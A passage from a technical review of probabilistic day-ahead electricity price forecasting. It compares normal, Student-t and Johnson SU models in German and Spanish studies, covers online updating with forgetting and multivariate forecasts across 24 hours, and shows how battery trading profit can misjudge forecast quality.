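They conclude that a little forgetting improves the forecasts, but the evidence is weaker for the normal model. A one-year memory lowered its CRPS by 1% but worsened its log score, and coverage fell by more than four percentage points. With Gaussian errors, a fall of that size means the forecast variance dropped by about 17% relative to the actual errors.

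The bias from ε² could explain most of this. The models have 43 linear terms, plus curves for residual load, fuel and carbon. With 43 active coefficients and a one-year memory, each error after an update is very roughly 89% of its size before, so ε² averages about 79% of e². The LASSO reduces the bias by removing some coefficients, while the curves increase it by adding others. The study did not test a version with e², which might have kept the gain in CRPS without the loss of coverage.

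In a simulation whose coefficients jumped about once every 1,000 observations, the best memory length was 256. More forgetting made the calculation slower because the passes took longer to converge with fewer effective observations.

### What the normal distribution costs

In the German study, the normal distribution made the forecasts only slightly worse. Its online CRPS was 1.5% above the Johnson SU's, and its 80% intervals had the best coverage of the three distributions. The Student-t had the best online log score, which suggests that heavy tails mattered more than skewness.

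The extra parameters also make updating harder, because one extreme price isn't enough to tell whether the spread, the skewness or the tails should change. Hirsch and colleagues found that whichever parameter the program updates first tends to change the most. Without the LASSO, the online Johnson SU model failed, with an average error above €10,000 per MWh.

The loss was larger in Spain, where prices were far more turbulent. Ciarreta, Muniain and Zarraga (2026), in *A distributional modelling approach with application to electricity price forecasting*, used hourly data from 2020 to 2024, which include the gas crisis and the war in Ukraine. They refitted their models every day on the previous two years and scored the forecasts for the last three years. All their models except the naive forecast, which repeats an earlier day's price, let the mean and spread depend on features, with a logarithmic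 link for the spread. The table gives the pinball loss in euros per MWh.

| Quantile | Naive | Normal | Johnson SU, fixed shape | Johnson SU, shape depends on features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.66 | 1.87 | 3.53 | 1.13 |
| 5% | 4.68 | 3.92 | 5.95 | 3.53 |
| 95% | 4.84 | 3.41 | 3.85 | 3.41 |
| 99% | 1.76 | 1.55 | 1.38 | 1.29 |

The normal model and the most flexible Johnson SU model had almost the same mean absolute error, at €19.44 and €19.39, and the same loss at the 95% quantile. But the Johnson SU model's loss was 17% lower at the 99% quantile and 40% lower at the 1% quantile, where the normal model did worse than the naive forecast.

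A likely reason is that Spanish prices had something close to a floor. The lowest price in the five years was −€2, although the rules allowed prices down to −€500 from July 2021. A normal forecast with mean 30 and standard deviation 20 has a 1% quantile of −€16.5, which is lower than any price that occurred. Changing the variance can't fix this, because a symmetric curve wide enough for the price spikes must also extend far below zero.

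A flexible distribution isn't enough on its own either. The Johnson SU with a fixed shape had almost twice the normal model's loss at the 1% quantile, though that figure was very uncertain, so a few bad fits may be responsible.

A trader who cares about the middle of the price distribution can use a Gaussian forecast whose variance depends on residual load. Someone who insures against price spikes or very low prices needs a forecast with separate parameters for the tails, or separately updated quantiles like those used for British and American net load.

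### All 24 hours together

A battery owner earns the difference between the prices at two different hours, and so needs to know how those prices move together. If each price has a standard deviation of €20, the difference has a standard deviation of €28 when the prices are independent and €13 when their correlation is 0.8.

*Online Multivariate Regularized Distributional Regression for High-dimensional Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting* (Hirsch, 2025) extends the method to all 24 hourly prices at once and lets the covariances between hours depend on features too. The program starts by treating the hours as independent, then adds direct links between neighbouring hours, then between hours two apart, and so on until the fit no longer improves enough. In a test on the training data, links between neighbouring hours brought nearly all the gain, and adding links between hours more than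 four or five apart made the forecasts worse.

The table gives results for 2021 to 2023, when prices were much more volatile than in the earlier study. RMSE and CRPS are in euros per MWh. The log score is for all 24 prices jointly, and a joint band counts as a success only if it contains all 24. The first three models have the same means.

| Model | RMSE | CRPS | Log score | Coverage of 95% joint band |
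|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, one variance per hour, no correlations | 39.8 | 20.5 | 128.8 | 77% |
| Normal, variance follows recent errors (GARCH), no correlations | 39.8 | 19.3 | 115.5 | 92% |
| Normal, one covariance matrix | 39.8 | 20.5 | 97.2 | 74% |
| Spread depends on features, no correlations | 46.2 | 21.1 | 116.1 | 98% |
| Spread depends on features, one correlation matrix | 43.4 | 20.3 | 92.3 | 96% |
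| Spread and correlations depend on features | 59.7 | 26.5 | 88.1 | 91% |

The full model had a better joint log score than the simpler models but much worse forecasts for individual hours, with an RMSE 50% higher than that of the first three. Hirsch attributes this to the weighting, which gives hours with a high predicted variance little influence on the fitted mean, even though those hours have the largest errors. The same weighting had improved the mean in the German study, where prices were calmer. The differences in log score don't only reflect how the models handle correlations, because the models with features also use Student-t distributions, which are penalized less for extreme prices than normal distributions are.

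Among the models without correlations, the GARCH variance did as well as the spread regression on log score and better on CRPS. In a crisis, recent errors may predict the next error better than residual load does. But the spread regression also included the variability of the past week's prices, so its weaker mean probably accounts for much of the difference in CRPS. An obvious next test would be to fit the mean with equal weights and use the features only for the spread.

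The full model takes about two minutes to fit on a laptop and a fraction of a second to update. Hirsch compared online updates with refits at various intervals and found that updating was more accurate for any small amount of computing time. Refitting on all past data was more accurate only when a large amount of computing time was available.

Hirsch and Ziel (2026), in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices*, show that a popular battery trading strategy can earn more when the forecast variance is wrong, so its profit is a poor way to judge such forecasts. For example, the trader offers to buy in the cheapest hour at up to the 80% quantile and to sell in the most expensive hour at no less than the 20% quantile, and trades only if the market accepts both offers. Suppose the two prices are independent, with means of €40 and €100 and standard deviations of €20. With the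 correct forecast, the trade goes through 64% of the time and earns an average of €47 per MWh a day, counting days without a trade and ignoring battery losses. If the forecaster overstates the standard deviation by half, the trade goes through 80% of the time and earns €55 on the same basis.
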